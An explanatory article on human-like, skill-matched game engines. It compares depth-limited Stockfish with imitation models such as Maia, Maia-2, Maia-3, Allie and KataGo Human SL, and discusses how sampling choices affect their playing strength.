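# Human-like, skill-matched game engines and their value as partners, teachers and supervised systems

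## What is a human-like game engine, and why is a weakened strong engine not one?

A game engine is a program that takes a position in a board game and returns a move. For most of the history of computer chess and computer Go, programmers wanted the strongest move they could get. Chess engines had overtaken every human player by 2005, and in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. A human-like engine is instead meant to choose the moves that people choose, and make the errors that people make, about as often as people do. Its developers usually also give it a target strength, such as that of a beginner or a strong club player. Such engines make good sparring partners, and some of their developers also hope to improve teaching and help people work with AI systems that outplay them.

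### How an engine finds its move

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine, chooses moves by search. It looks ahead through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It scores each position where it stops, then picks the move with the best score, assuming the opponent also replies as well as possible. The length of these lines, in half-moves, is the search depth. Stockfish's developers give the example of a forced checkmate in five moves, which takes a depth of nine to find. They add that the modern program drops most branches early and follows many others past the nominal depth, so the number is only a rough guide to how far it looks. Engines traditionally give scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is how far its score falls below that of the engine's best move.

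AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program from DeepMind, combines search with a neural network that has two outputs. The policy gives a probability to each legal move, and the value estimates the probability that the player to move will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how the network learned both without human games. It started with random weights and played against itself, running a Monte Carlo tree search before every move. In the main experiment, each search ran 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and plays forward, choosing the move with the highest Q + U at each step. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already visited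 it. The search therefore tries moves with a high policy probability first, and a move's bonus shrinks as its visits add up.

After the search, the most-visited moves are usually stronger than the moves the raw policy favours. Training then shifts the policy towards the visit counts and the value towards the result of the game, and the improved network plays the next round of games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Much of its strength came from search. A larger network, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 when it searched and 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching.

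Self-play engines of this kind include AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess; Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source version of AlphaZero; and the main network of the Go program KataGo. They are trained only to win, not to resemble a person. An imitation model is trained on records of human games to predict the move the person played, good or bad. Silver and his colleagues trained one of each with the same network design, using expert games from the Go server KGS for the imitation model. The imitation model was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training, so the model that played more like a professional was not the stronger player.

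### Ratings and ranks

An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. In the usual formula, a player who is D points ahead should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. For a gap of 200 points, that is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure, which leaves 0.24 for the weaker player. A draw counts as half a point, so 76 points from 100 games might mean 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

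The expected score between two players depends only on the gap between their ratings, so it would stay the same if everyone in their pool gained 500 points. This is why ratings from different sites are not interchangeable. Most of the research on human-like chess uses games from Lichess, a free site with its own scale, based on a descendant of Elo named Glicko-2. Around 2020 the mean Lichess rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 1100 on Lichess is weak, at roughly the 20th percentile, and one rated 1900 is a good amateur.

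Go players more often speak of ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks then rise to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half their games. Ranks also differ between countries, and a 2 kyu in one may be a 5 kyu in another. European Go ratings put 1 dan at 2100 and space nearby ranks 100 points apart, so a 1 kyu should beat a 2 kyu about 71% of the time. Under the American system, the figure is about 83%.

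### The 2020 test of weakened engines

Once engines could beat everybody, playing them stopped being much fun. Chess sites responded by weakening them, most often by capping the search depth, which gave ordinary players opponents they could beat. Many players had the impression that these opponents still did not play like people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found no existing measurement of whether this was true, so they measured it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*.

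They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's most likely move is the one the human played. For an engine such as Stockfish, they used the move the engine picks. They sorted Lichess games into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They left out games at the fastest time controls, the first ten half-moves of every game (which players often know by heart), and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. About 500,000 positions remained in each group. An ordinary position has some thirty legal moves, so random guessing would score around 3%. No single model can come near 100% across all the groups, because players of different strength choose different moves in the same position.

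They then ran Stockfish at each depth limit from 1 to 15, and eight Leela networks taken from different stages of self-play training. The Leela ratings in the table are on that project's internal scale and do not correspond to Lichess ratings.

| Engine | Rating group it matched best | Accuracy in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
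| Stockfish, depth 9 | 1900 | 39.8% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 1900 | 40.6% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |

Across all the groups, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones, including the version that looked only one half-move ahead. Limiting the search depth made the engine weaker but did not make it play more like weaker people. Depths 11, 13 and 15 differ considerably in strength, yet their accuracy was almost identical. The strongest version was generally the best at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players. This is because weak players find plenty of good moves, especially obvious ones such as recapturing a piece, and a strong engine chooses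 those moves too.

The Leela networks failed in a different way. The weak ones matched the moves of 1100-rated players only slightly better than those of stronger players, and the two weakest in the table matched fewer moves than any version of Stockfish. Each network's accuracy barely changed with the players' rating. Leela 2700, for example, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A network partway through self-play training evidently does not resemble a human learner of similar strength.

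These percentages are for the engines of 2020, and Stockfish has since replaced its hand-written scoring rules with a neural network. The same team also trained nine models, called Maia, to imitate Lichess players, one for each rating group. These already matched human moves more often, never less than 46% of the time and up to nearly 53%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for their latest successor, Maia-3, on a different set of positions.

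### Errors no person would make

The University of Toronto CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, describes depth-limited Stockfish as playing "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in". Up to its depth limit, the engine still calculates thoroughly and scores positions with all its usual knowledge. It makes mistakes when the bad consequences of a move appear just beyond that limit, which has little to do with what a person finds hard to notice.

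Another common way to weaken an engine is to add noise to its choice of moves. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, lowering the Skill Level setting makes the program play a weaker move with a certain probability. A player on a computer-chess forum posted a game in which Lichess's level 2 Stockfish could have given checkmate with its rook but moved the rook to another square for no purpose. ImNotStockfish, in *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, replied that this level has at most 100 milliseconds of search time, a depth of at most 5 and a skill level of −5. A depth of 5 is more than enough to find a mate in one, so the skill setting is the more likely cause of the mistake. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested only depth limits, so their figures do not show how well an engine weakened by added noise matches human moves.

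Beginners and weakened engines both overlook mates, but not the same ones. Human mistakes are partly predictable, so a strong engine with added randomness is not a fair copy of a weak player. The CSSLab found that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, shows a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that, by the models' predictions, players stop choosing at a rating of about 1500. People of a given level share their mistakes, and an engine that errs at random or because its search depth is limited does not share them.

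### Human-like, skill-matched and skill-compatible

Discussions of these engines often conflate three properties. An engine is human-like if it chooses moves and makes errors with the same frequencies as people. It is skill-matched if it scores about half the points against people of the rating it is set to. It is skill-compatible if a weaker partner who takes over from it, or shares the decision with it, can still do well. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the imitation model Allie, defines a "skill-calibrated" engine as one that is evenly matched with its opponents while keeping humanlike play. This term combines the first two properties, but an engine can have either without the other.

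Weakened Stockfish can be skill-matched without being human-like. A site can adjust its settings until players of a given rating win half their games against it, but this doesn't make its moves more human. In a survey after the game, one of Allie's opponents praised its "human-reasonable moves" over "Stockfish level 1 making absurd mistakes". The player knew Allie was a program, so the remark is an impression, not the result of a blind test.

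Maia 1100 predicts the moves of players rated around 1100 better than the other Maias do, but it is stronger than they are. Anderson and colleagues compare it to a committee of 1100-rated players, because it picks the move such players most commonly make, and their individual mistakes average out.

Skill-compatibility comes from *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), which tested engines in a form of team chess. A strong engine and a weak one share a side, and a coin flip before each move decides which of them plays it. Maia 1100 was the weak partner on both teams. One engine in the strong role allowed for the chance that its partner would play the next move when it evaluated positions, and its team scored 66% against a team led by Leela. That engine was neither at its partner's level nor trained to move like a person, and it scored 14% against Leela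 in ordinary chess. When Maia itself took the strong role, its team did not beat Leela's, so resembling its partner in style and strength did not make it a good senior teammate. Both partners in these games were programs, and the results could differ with a human partner.

### Four claims for human-like play

Since the first Maia paper, the people who build these engines have said they hope for more than an enjoyable opponent. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg saw "growing potential for humans to learn from and collaborate with algorithms". But they thought machines approach problems so differently from people that the machines' solutions may be "uninterpretable, hard to learn from, or even dangerous for humans to follow".

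The teammate claim is that a human-like system makes a better partner than a stronger one with an alien style. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg propose to design for collaboration "by first accurately modeling granular human decision-making". Hamade and colleagues also criticize strong engines, noting that players who copy an engine's recommended move often cannot follow it up. But they propose skill-compatibility as the remedy, and their experiment suggests that having a model of the partner may help more than resembling the partner.

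The argument for teaching with a human-like engine is that it can predict the learner's likely next mistake. Anderson and colleagues want Maia to go through a player's games and separate predictable blunders from random ones, because they think the player can work on the predictable ones. Microsoft's *Project Maia* page warns that recommending an advanced move to a novice "may be dangerous", since the novice may not understand the position that follows.

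Papers seldom state outright that people can anticipate a system that plays as they do. The idea appears mostly as a complaint about strong engines, whose moves Zhang and colleagues call "inscrutable even to human experts", or as a hope, as when Monroe and colleagues write of "mutual understanding" between people and models. Move-matching accuracy does not test the idea directly, because it measures how well the model predicts people's moves, not how well people can predict the model's.

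Oversight is the most ambitious of the four. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg say that people will keep working beside machines that outperform them, partly because rules require human oversight of important decisions. In the Allie paper, Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that skill calibration could help where superhuman systems have "to collaborate with and be overseen by imperfect human partners". This argument has a gap, because an engine that scores half the points against a 1500-rated player is not playing at a superhuman level in those games, and the systems that people most need help overseeing are those that outplay them.

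## How does a model learn to play like people of a given level?

Testing these claims first requires an engine that plays like people of a chosen level. Builders of such engines all start by training an imitation model. For each position from a recorded human game, a training program compares the network's move probabilities with the move the person played. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that move. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives a loss of 3.0. After each batch of positions, the program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to slightly reduce the loss on those positions.

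The loss doesn't depend on whether the move was good. Suppose 60% of the players who reach a certain position make a pawn capture that loses the game, and 40% don't. The average loss is lowest when the network gives the capture a probability of 60%. With enough games, a network therefore learns how often people make each mistake, as well as each good move. The developers still have to decide which people the network should imitate and how to present the board to it. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from better answers to those two questions.

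### Maia: a network for each level

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network for each skill level, using games between players at that level. They built nine training sets for ratings from 1100 to 1900, each with 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating group. As in their test of weakened engines, they left out the fastest games and hurried moves. For comparison, Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength in 12 million games of self-play.

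Maia's networks are small and similar in design to Leela's. They are convolutional: they represent the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids and compute each new layer by combining every square with its neighbours. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, each has a policy output and a value output, but it learns both from human games. The team also tried a network with four times as many blocks of layers and five times as many grids in each, but it predicted moves only slightly better.

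Leaving out search made a much bigger difference. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a short search of ten simulations, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and longer searches made no further difference. This is probably because search steers the model towards moves that turn out well several turns later, and amateurs in fast games often don't look that far ahead.

The network also receives the 12 half-moves that led up to the position, which added about 3 points. This history helps because people carry on with plans they have already begun, and their last few moves reveal those plans. It should hardly matter for finding the best move, which depends almost entirely on the position on the board.

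Each network was best at predicting the moves of players close to its own level. Maia 1100 peaked at 50.8%, Maia 1500 at 52.2% and Maia 1900 at 52.9%, and accuracy fell on either side of the peak. Accuracy was lowest, at 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. The peak was usually one rating group above the players in the training games. The averaging effect that makes Maia 1100 stronger than the players it imitates may explain this.

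Even Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 picked the same move in 65% of positions, and networks at neighbouring levels agreed in nearly 80%. Much of what a human-like engine has to learn is therefore the same at every level, yet each of the nine networks had to learn it from scratch.

### Maia-2: one network for all levels

Training the nine networks separately wasted effort and, worse, made their predictions inconsistent across skill levels. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports testing them on a chess puzzle with a checkmate in one move. Maia 1100 found the mate, but Maia 1700, which was supposed to be stronger, missed it. People don't usually stop finding such mates as they improve. Because nothing in the training tied one network's predictions to the next one's, small accidental differences between them could look like changes in skill.

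Tang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They called a model's treatment of a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises at every step from the lowest rating to the highest. The nine original Maia networks were monotonic in about 1% of positions, and Maia-2, which Tang and colleagues built to replace them, was monotonic in 27%. The test is strict, because nine probabilities in random order would pass it only once in 362,880 tries, and a small error in a single network is enough to fail it. Even a perfect model of people might not reach 100%, since some mistakes come from half-learned ideas that complete beginners don't have yet.

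Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The original Maia had no information about the opponent and trained only on games between players of similar rating. Such games are far more common on Lichess than uneven ones, so Tang and colleagues over-sampled the uneven games. They kept 169 million of 5.1 billion games, using only rapid games, which give each player roughly 8 to 15 minutes, because faster games contain more hasty moves.

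The ratings fall into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. For each category, the network learns a vector of 128 numbers. Maia-2 combines these vectors with the position using attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. Attention works on a list of items called tokens. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It updates each token by comparing its query with every key. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the updated token.

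In Maia-2, a convolutional network first condenses the position into eight grids, each of which can record a different feature of the board. These grids are the tokens. The network then joins the vectors for the player to move, e_a, and the opponent, e_o, multiplies them by a learned matrix W, and adds the result to the queries:

Q* = Q + [e_a, e_o]W

The new queries determine how much weight each feature gets:

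softmax(Q*Kᵀ/√d) V

Here K and V are the keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Changing the rating changes the queries, so the same board features lead to different results for a beginner and an expert. Tang and colleagues call this skill-aware attention. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a later study of *Maia-2*'s internals, notes that the network's final layer, which turns the result into move probabilities, is the same for every rating. The rating can therefore affect the move only through the attention that comes before it.

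Tang and colleagues also checked what information remains after this step. They trained simple linear models, called probes, to recover facts about the position from the network's internal numbers. After the attention blocks, the probes recovered Stockfish's evaluation of the position better at high rating settings than at low ones. They could tell whether the player could capture the enemy queen about equally well at every setting. They also recovered the evaluation less well after the attention blocks than before them, perhaps because the network filters out information that players of the given level don't use.

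The player's own rating affects the predicted move much more than the opponent's rating does. Varying the player's rating changed the prediction in up to 22% of positions, while varying the opponent's changed it in at most 6%.

On test games from December 2019, Maia-2 averaged 53.3% across three bands of players, against 51.4% for Maia 1500, the best single network of the original nine. This comparison overstates the improvement, since nobody would use Maia 1500 for every player. Using the best original network for each band, from the three of the nine that Tang and colleagues tested, gives an average of 52.4% and shrinks the improvement to 0.8 points. Maia-2 improves more clearly on coherence, which matters most to anyone who wants to show a player what play at the next level looks like.

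Maia-2 also omits the move history. Tang and colleagues considered its effect "anecdotally small" and wanted a model that could handle puzzles and other positions that come without previous moves. But the original Maia had gained 3 points from history, which suggested that leaving it out would make predictions worse.

### Allie: the game as a list of moves

Zhang and colleagues instead used the move history as the only input. Their model, Allie, is a transformer of the kind that predicts the next word of a text, but its vocabulary consists of the 1,968 possible chess moves, each written as a starting and an ending square. Allie isn't given the board position, so it has to work out where the pieces are from the moves so far, much as a person does when playing blindfold.

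Allie's developers started from the parameters of GPT-2, an old language model from OpenAI, and trained the 355-million-parameter network on 91 million blitz games from 2022. In blitz, each player usually has 3 to 5 minutes for the whole game. Allie learned the rules from the games alone. In real games, its top choice was practically always legal. In games made of random moves, where positions look nothing like normal chess, its top choice was still legal 96.6% of the time when the king was in check and most moves were illegal.

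Maia-2's rating categories have an awkward property that Allie avoids. Players rated 1101 and 1199 share a category and get the same vector, while a player rated 1200 gets a different one. A separate token for every possible rating would remove the boundaries, but there would be few games for each, and nothing would indicate that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Zhang and colleagues had the network learn only two vectors, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, and blended them for every rating k in between:

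e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

For a player rated 1500, γ is (3000 − 1500)/2500 = 0.6, so the token is 60% weak and 40% strong. At 1505, the token barely changes, to 59.8% weak and 40.2% strong. Each game begins with two of these tokens, one for each player, followed by the moves.

Tang and colleagues had chosen categories because players' behaviour does not change linearly as their ratings rise. However, the output can still change nonlinearly when the input is blended linearly, because the network's later layers can respond to the blend in complicated ways. Blending also lets games at every rating help train the same two vectors.

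Allie has three outputs: the next move, the time a person would spend on it, and the result of the game. For each move in the training data, the loss is

−log p(move) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

with the result counted as 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. Predicted and actual thinking times had a correlation of 0.70. Allie tended to predict shorter thinks than people took, probably because most blitz moves take under five seconds and a low guess is usually safe. The predicted time later came in useful for deciding how long the program should search. Other developers have gone on to build models that also take account of the clock.

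Resigning is another item in Allie's vocabulary. Allie resigns when it gives that item a higher probability than any legal move and predicts a result below −0.9 for itself. In the test games, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the player had not. Training a program only to win does not reward resigning, and earlier chess engines that imitated people modelled only their moves.

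### Maia-3: the squares as tokens

Allie's list of moves has a drawback too. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence that networks that read such lists rebuild the whole board at every token instead of dividing the work among the tokens. They also object to Maia-2's use of grids as tokens, because every grid covers the whole board. For Maia-3, which appeared in May 2026, they made each of the 64 squares a token.

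Maia-3 represents each square as a token of 352 numbers. Twelve numbers record which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, stands on the square, and the token includes these for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 96. The rest are two 128-number vectors, one for each player's rating. These work as in Allie, except that the two ends of the scale are 0 and 5000, so a 1500-rated player's vector is 70% weak and 30% strong.

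Attention compares tokens without regard to where they are on the board, so a network needs some other way to represent position. In text, nearby words are usually more closely related than distant ones, but distance is a poor guide on a chessboard. A bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner if the diagonal is open. Which squares are related also depends on the pieces, since a knight's jump between two squares is irrelevant if there is no knight.

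Monroe and colleagues solve this with geometric attention bias. At each layer, the network compresses the board into a short summary and uses it to mix a set of learned templates. Each template is a 64-by-64 table with a number for every pair of squares. The network adds the mixed table to the usual attention scores:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ/√d + bᵢⱼ(board)

Here qᵢ is the query of square i, kⱼ the key of square j, and bᵢⱼ the bias for that pair. In one example, the usual scores pick out important pieces, while the bias favours squares a rook's move away. Together they direct a white rook's attention to a pinned black knight on the same file. In one part of a related network built to play strong chess, the bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and shifts to king moves towards the end, when kings become active.

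The network also organizes its output by square, scoring each pair of starting and destination squares. This covers every legal move except for the choice of piece when a pawn reaches the far side, which a small addition handles.

Monroe and colleagues trained three sizes of Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all levels from below 600 to above 2600 had about equal weight. They used the smallest version, with 5 million parameters, to check which parts of the design helped. Replacing the geometric bias with a standard method lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 54.7% or 54.6%, depending on the method. Removing the past positions lowered it to 54.0%. Extending the history from 7 positions to 31 did not improve accuracy further. History helped most at low ratings, so leaving it out of Maia-2 had reduced accuracy most for the weaker players its developers hoped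 to teach.

### How the models compare

The chess models were all tested on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. Zhang and colleagues compiled the positions, leaving out opening moves and hurried moves as in the 2020 test. In the table, "Maia" means whichever of the nine original networks was closest to the player's rating. The parameter counts come from Monroe and colleagues.

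| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million |

Sampling error is only about 0.1 points, so even the small differences are real on these positions, but not all of them reflect better design. Allie and Maia-3 trained on blitz games, and Allie's came from the same year as the test. Maia-2 trained on rapid games, for which Lichess keeps separate ratings. An 1800 in rapid is considerably weaker than an 1800 in blitz, so when Maia-2 is given a blitz rating, it imitates weaker players than the ones in the test. That alone could explain why it beats the original Maia by only 0.4 points here.

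The original Maia's score of 51.6% may also be too low, because the test may have supplied only the current board. Monroe and colleagues list Maia as a model without history, although its developers gave it the previous 12 half-moves and found that they helped.

Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 is a language model that OpenAI did not build to play chess. Zhang and colleagues gave it the moves so far as text and took its continuation. Their prompt named the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. Even so, it matched ordinary players' moves more often than either of the first two Maias. GPT-3.5 is much larger and may have seen a great many chess games in training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is best. But it does show that a model can match 53.7% of moves without being given the player's actual rating.

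The large version of Maia-3 also predicted human moves more accurately than a version of Allie with search, which reached 55.9%. In *Matilda* (July 2026), Carlson still called Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves.

### Go: one network from 20 kyu to 9 dan

Go programs imitated human players long before Maia. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, a forum post by KataGo's developer, Crazy Stone and Zen had networks trained on human games before AlphaGo, and these played at a low to middling dan level without search. Interest shifted away from imitation once self-play proved much stronger. The older programs also needed a different network or bot for each level, much like the first Maia.

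KataGo's Human SL, released in July 2024, is a single network that covers the whole range of playing levels. "SL" stands for supervised learning, which means training on examples with known answers, in this case the moves people played. The user sets a rank, and the network predicts what players of that rank would do. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it can also predict moves in handicap games and the play of professionals in a given year, going back to 1800.

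KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* shows how the prediction changes with rank, using a version of the network from partway through training. In the example, Black is to move near a loose group of white stones. Set to 20 kyu, the network predicts that Black will follow White and play right next to the last stone. At 1 dan, it mainly predicts moves that spoil the shape of White's stones, which takes some knowledge of which local patterns are weak. At 9 dan, its top prediction is an attack on White's most vulnerable point, which KataGo's own analysis rates among the best moves on the board. The moves predicted for the weaker ranks are different kinds of move, not random departures from the 9 dan choice.

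The date setting captures changes in fashion. For centuries, professionals seldom invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges, early in the game. Self-play programs did it often, and human players copied them. When the developer moved the date across 2017 and 2018, the network's predictions for this move changed sharply. A network that ignored dates would average over the two periods and describe neither well. The same problem could affect chess models trained on one year's games and used to predict another's, though opening fashions matter less there because the usual tests skip the first moves.

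The developer also suggested using the network to estimate a player's rank from their moves. For each rank, this would involve adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gives to the player's moves, then converting the totals into probabilities for the ranks. If the network finds the moves much more likely at 5 kyu than at any other rank, the player is probably a 5 kyu. The developer had not tried this and doubted that very unlikely moves should count in full.

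KataGo's Human SL network came with example positions rather than a move-matching score, so it is hard to compare with the chess models. Its developers liken its predictions without search to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading means working out the sequences that follow a move. Strong players do read, so the predictions become less accurate at high dan ranks.

### Why accuracy stops well short of 100%

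In six years, accuracy on the shared test has risen by about five and a half points. It has not risen further partly because people of the same rating play different moves in the same position, and even one player may choose differently on another day. In the earlier example, where 60% of players grab the pawn, a perfect model predicts the capture and is right 60% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the average, over all positions, of the share of players who choose the most popular move. Nobody knows that figure for ordinary games, because after the opening most positions occur only once.

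This ceiling depends on what information the model has. The previous moves can reveal that a player is attacking on one side of the board, which makes some replies more likely. Knowing who the player is should help even more, so researchers have built models of individual players. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much probability the model gave the human's move, which is part of what it has learned. *UniMaia* (2026), a project to steer human-like chess models with written instructions, therefore reports this probability, averaged over positions, alongside accuracy.

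Zhang and colleagues thought the main limit on Allie was the supply of games. When they trained it on half the data, accuracy fell by 1.0 points. A model about a third the size was 1.2 points less accurate, but one twice the size was only 0.3 points more accurate. Halving the training time made almost no difference, because Allie went through its games about 40 times in a full run. A year of Lichess blitz is already a large part of all the human games on the internet, so it would be hard to find ten times as many.

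Maia-3's results complicate this diagnosis. It scored 1.4 points higher than Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters. Maia-3 had games from more years to draw on, but the choice of geometric bias alone made a difference of about 0.7 points when everything else stayed the same. Allie had therefore not learned everything it could from its games.

Monroe and colleagues found that the limits on predicting players' moves differ with the level of play. Among weak and middling players, larger models helped little and accuracy seemed to level off at around 50%. These players' moves are simple enough to model, but inconsistent. Among strong players, accuracy depended much more on the size and design of the network, and Maia-3 beat Allie without search by up to 5 points. The accuracy curves suggest that weak play has high aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, while strong play has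 high epistemic uncertainty, which a better model can reduce. But the curves don't measure chance directly, and new information about weak players could still make their moves easier to predict.

To predict the moves of the very strongest players, a model seems to need calculation as well. Carlson's program Matilda takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, scores each with Stockfish, and uses a small additional network to adjust their probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The player's move was among Maia-3's 16 in 99.7% of cases, but Maia-3 often ranked a tempting move first that failed for tactical reasons the human had seen. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, Stockfish scores were available for only some of the positions, and accuracy hardly changed.

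Carlson also found that between 76% and 98% of the raw moves above 3000 came from openly labelled computer accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Removing these accounts left only 105 players in the evaluation. A model trained on unfiltered games from the top of the scale would largely learn to imitate engines. Some undetected cheating may remain in the filtered games, which would make Stockfish appear to predict human play better than it does.

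These results also explain why search hurt the first Maia and helped Matilda. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg were predicting the moves of amateurs, who often overlook what a search would find, while players above 3000 overlook much less.

### Can one design be both strong and human-like?

Monroe and colleagues argue that "human compatibility and task performance need not be opposing goals". Their main evidence is that Chessformer, the design behind Maia-3, also made Leela stronger. They trained a 191-million-parameter version on Leela's self-play games instead of human ones, and it made the engine more than 100 Elo points stronger than a convolutional network of similar size did. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later beat Stockfish in the final of one major computer tournament and finished ahead of it in two others.

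The argument is sound for the design, because a network that represents the board well learns chess more easily, whether the examples come from club players or from a superhuman engine. But Leela's network and Maia-3 have different parameters, since one is trained to find the best move and the other to play like a person. These goals also diverged in the AlphaGo Zero experiments, where the network that better predicted professionals' moves was the weaker player.

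For a single network, the conflict between predicting human moves and playing well depends on the level it imitates. A model that faithfully imitates 1100-rated players has to blunder as they do, but one that imitates grandmasters has to play very well, so a better prediction will usually also be a better move. Maia-3 made its largest gains at high ratings, which is why Monroe and colleagues believe future work on imitation should concentrate on strong players.

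## How can a move predictor be made to play at the right strength?

A program that uses an imitation model has to turn the model's probabilities into a single move. It can always play the most likely move, or it can sample a move at random, so that a move with a probability of 20% is played one time in five. Neither method reliably matches the strength of the players the model learned from. In tests with one Go network, the two methods produced opponents several ranks apart.

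### The likeliest move or a random draw

Always playing the most likely move works like a majority vote. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, imagine a position with one winning move and one losing move, where six players in ten choose the winning one. A good model gives the two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%. A program that plays the most likely move wins every time, while the players it imitates win six times in ten. The same effect makes Maia 1100 stronger than the players in its training games.

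A vote can also pick a bad move. If taking a pawn loses the game but 60% of players take it, the program will take it every time. But different players make mistakes in different positions, so most mistakes are minority choices and are outvoted.

Sampling from the model's predictions keeps the less common human choices. If a model accounted for everything that influences a player's next move and predicted it perfectly, sampled games would contain the same mixture of good and bad moves as human games, and the program would have the right strength. Real models are less exact and spread a little probability over moves that no person would consider. If a chess position has 25 absurd moves and the model gives each a probability of 0.2%, the program will play one of them 5% of the time.

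*Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) uses the same figure. If a model assigns 95% probability to the right move and 5% to strange blunders, and samples its moves accordingly, it will blunder about twice in a 40-move game. Only about 13% of its games (0.95⁴⁰) will contain no such blunder. Move-matching accuracy doesn't detect this problem because it is based only on the model's most likely move, which in this example is always right.

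A program can also choose a point between the two methods. It raises every probability to a power ρ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′(a) = p(a)^ρ / Σ_b p(b)^ρ

With ρ = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as ρ grows, it comes closer to always playing the most likely move. With ρ = 2, a 60/40 choice becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69/31. If a single blunder has the whole 5%, its probability falls to about 0.3%, or from two blunders per game to one in nine games. A modest exponent therefore removes most of the rare errors but leaves close choices fairly close. Many programs express ρ as a temperature, equal to 1/ρ.

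### Human SL against programs of known rank

Hsueh and Ikeda tested these methods on KataGo's Human SL, the Go network that takes a rank as one of its inputs. Finding enough human opponents is difficult, so they used two programs whose strength is well known, GNU Go (about 8 kyu on the Go server KGS) and Pachi (at its 3 kyu and 2 dan settings). Human SL played 200 games against each, set to the same rank as its opponent, so it should have won about half.

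Human SL won 82.5% of its games at 8 kyu, 97.5% at 3 kyu and 96.0% at 2 dan when it always played the most likely move. When it sampled its moves, it won 28.0%, 38.5% and 24.5%. By the Elo formula, the two methods are about 430 points apart at 8 kyu and more than 700 apart at 3 kyu and 2 dan, a difference of four to seven ranks on the European scale.

Hsueh and Ikeda suggest two reasons why sampling is too weak. The model may not have learned human play well enough, and a single terrible move can lose the game. The second reason can't be enough by itself, since people also make game-losing moves and an exact model would make them equally often. But it explains why making slightly more bad moves than people do weakens play so much. There are also more chances to make a bad move in Go than in chess, because a Go player often makes more than 100 moves in a game.

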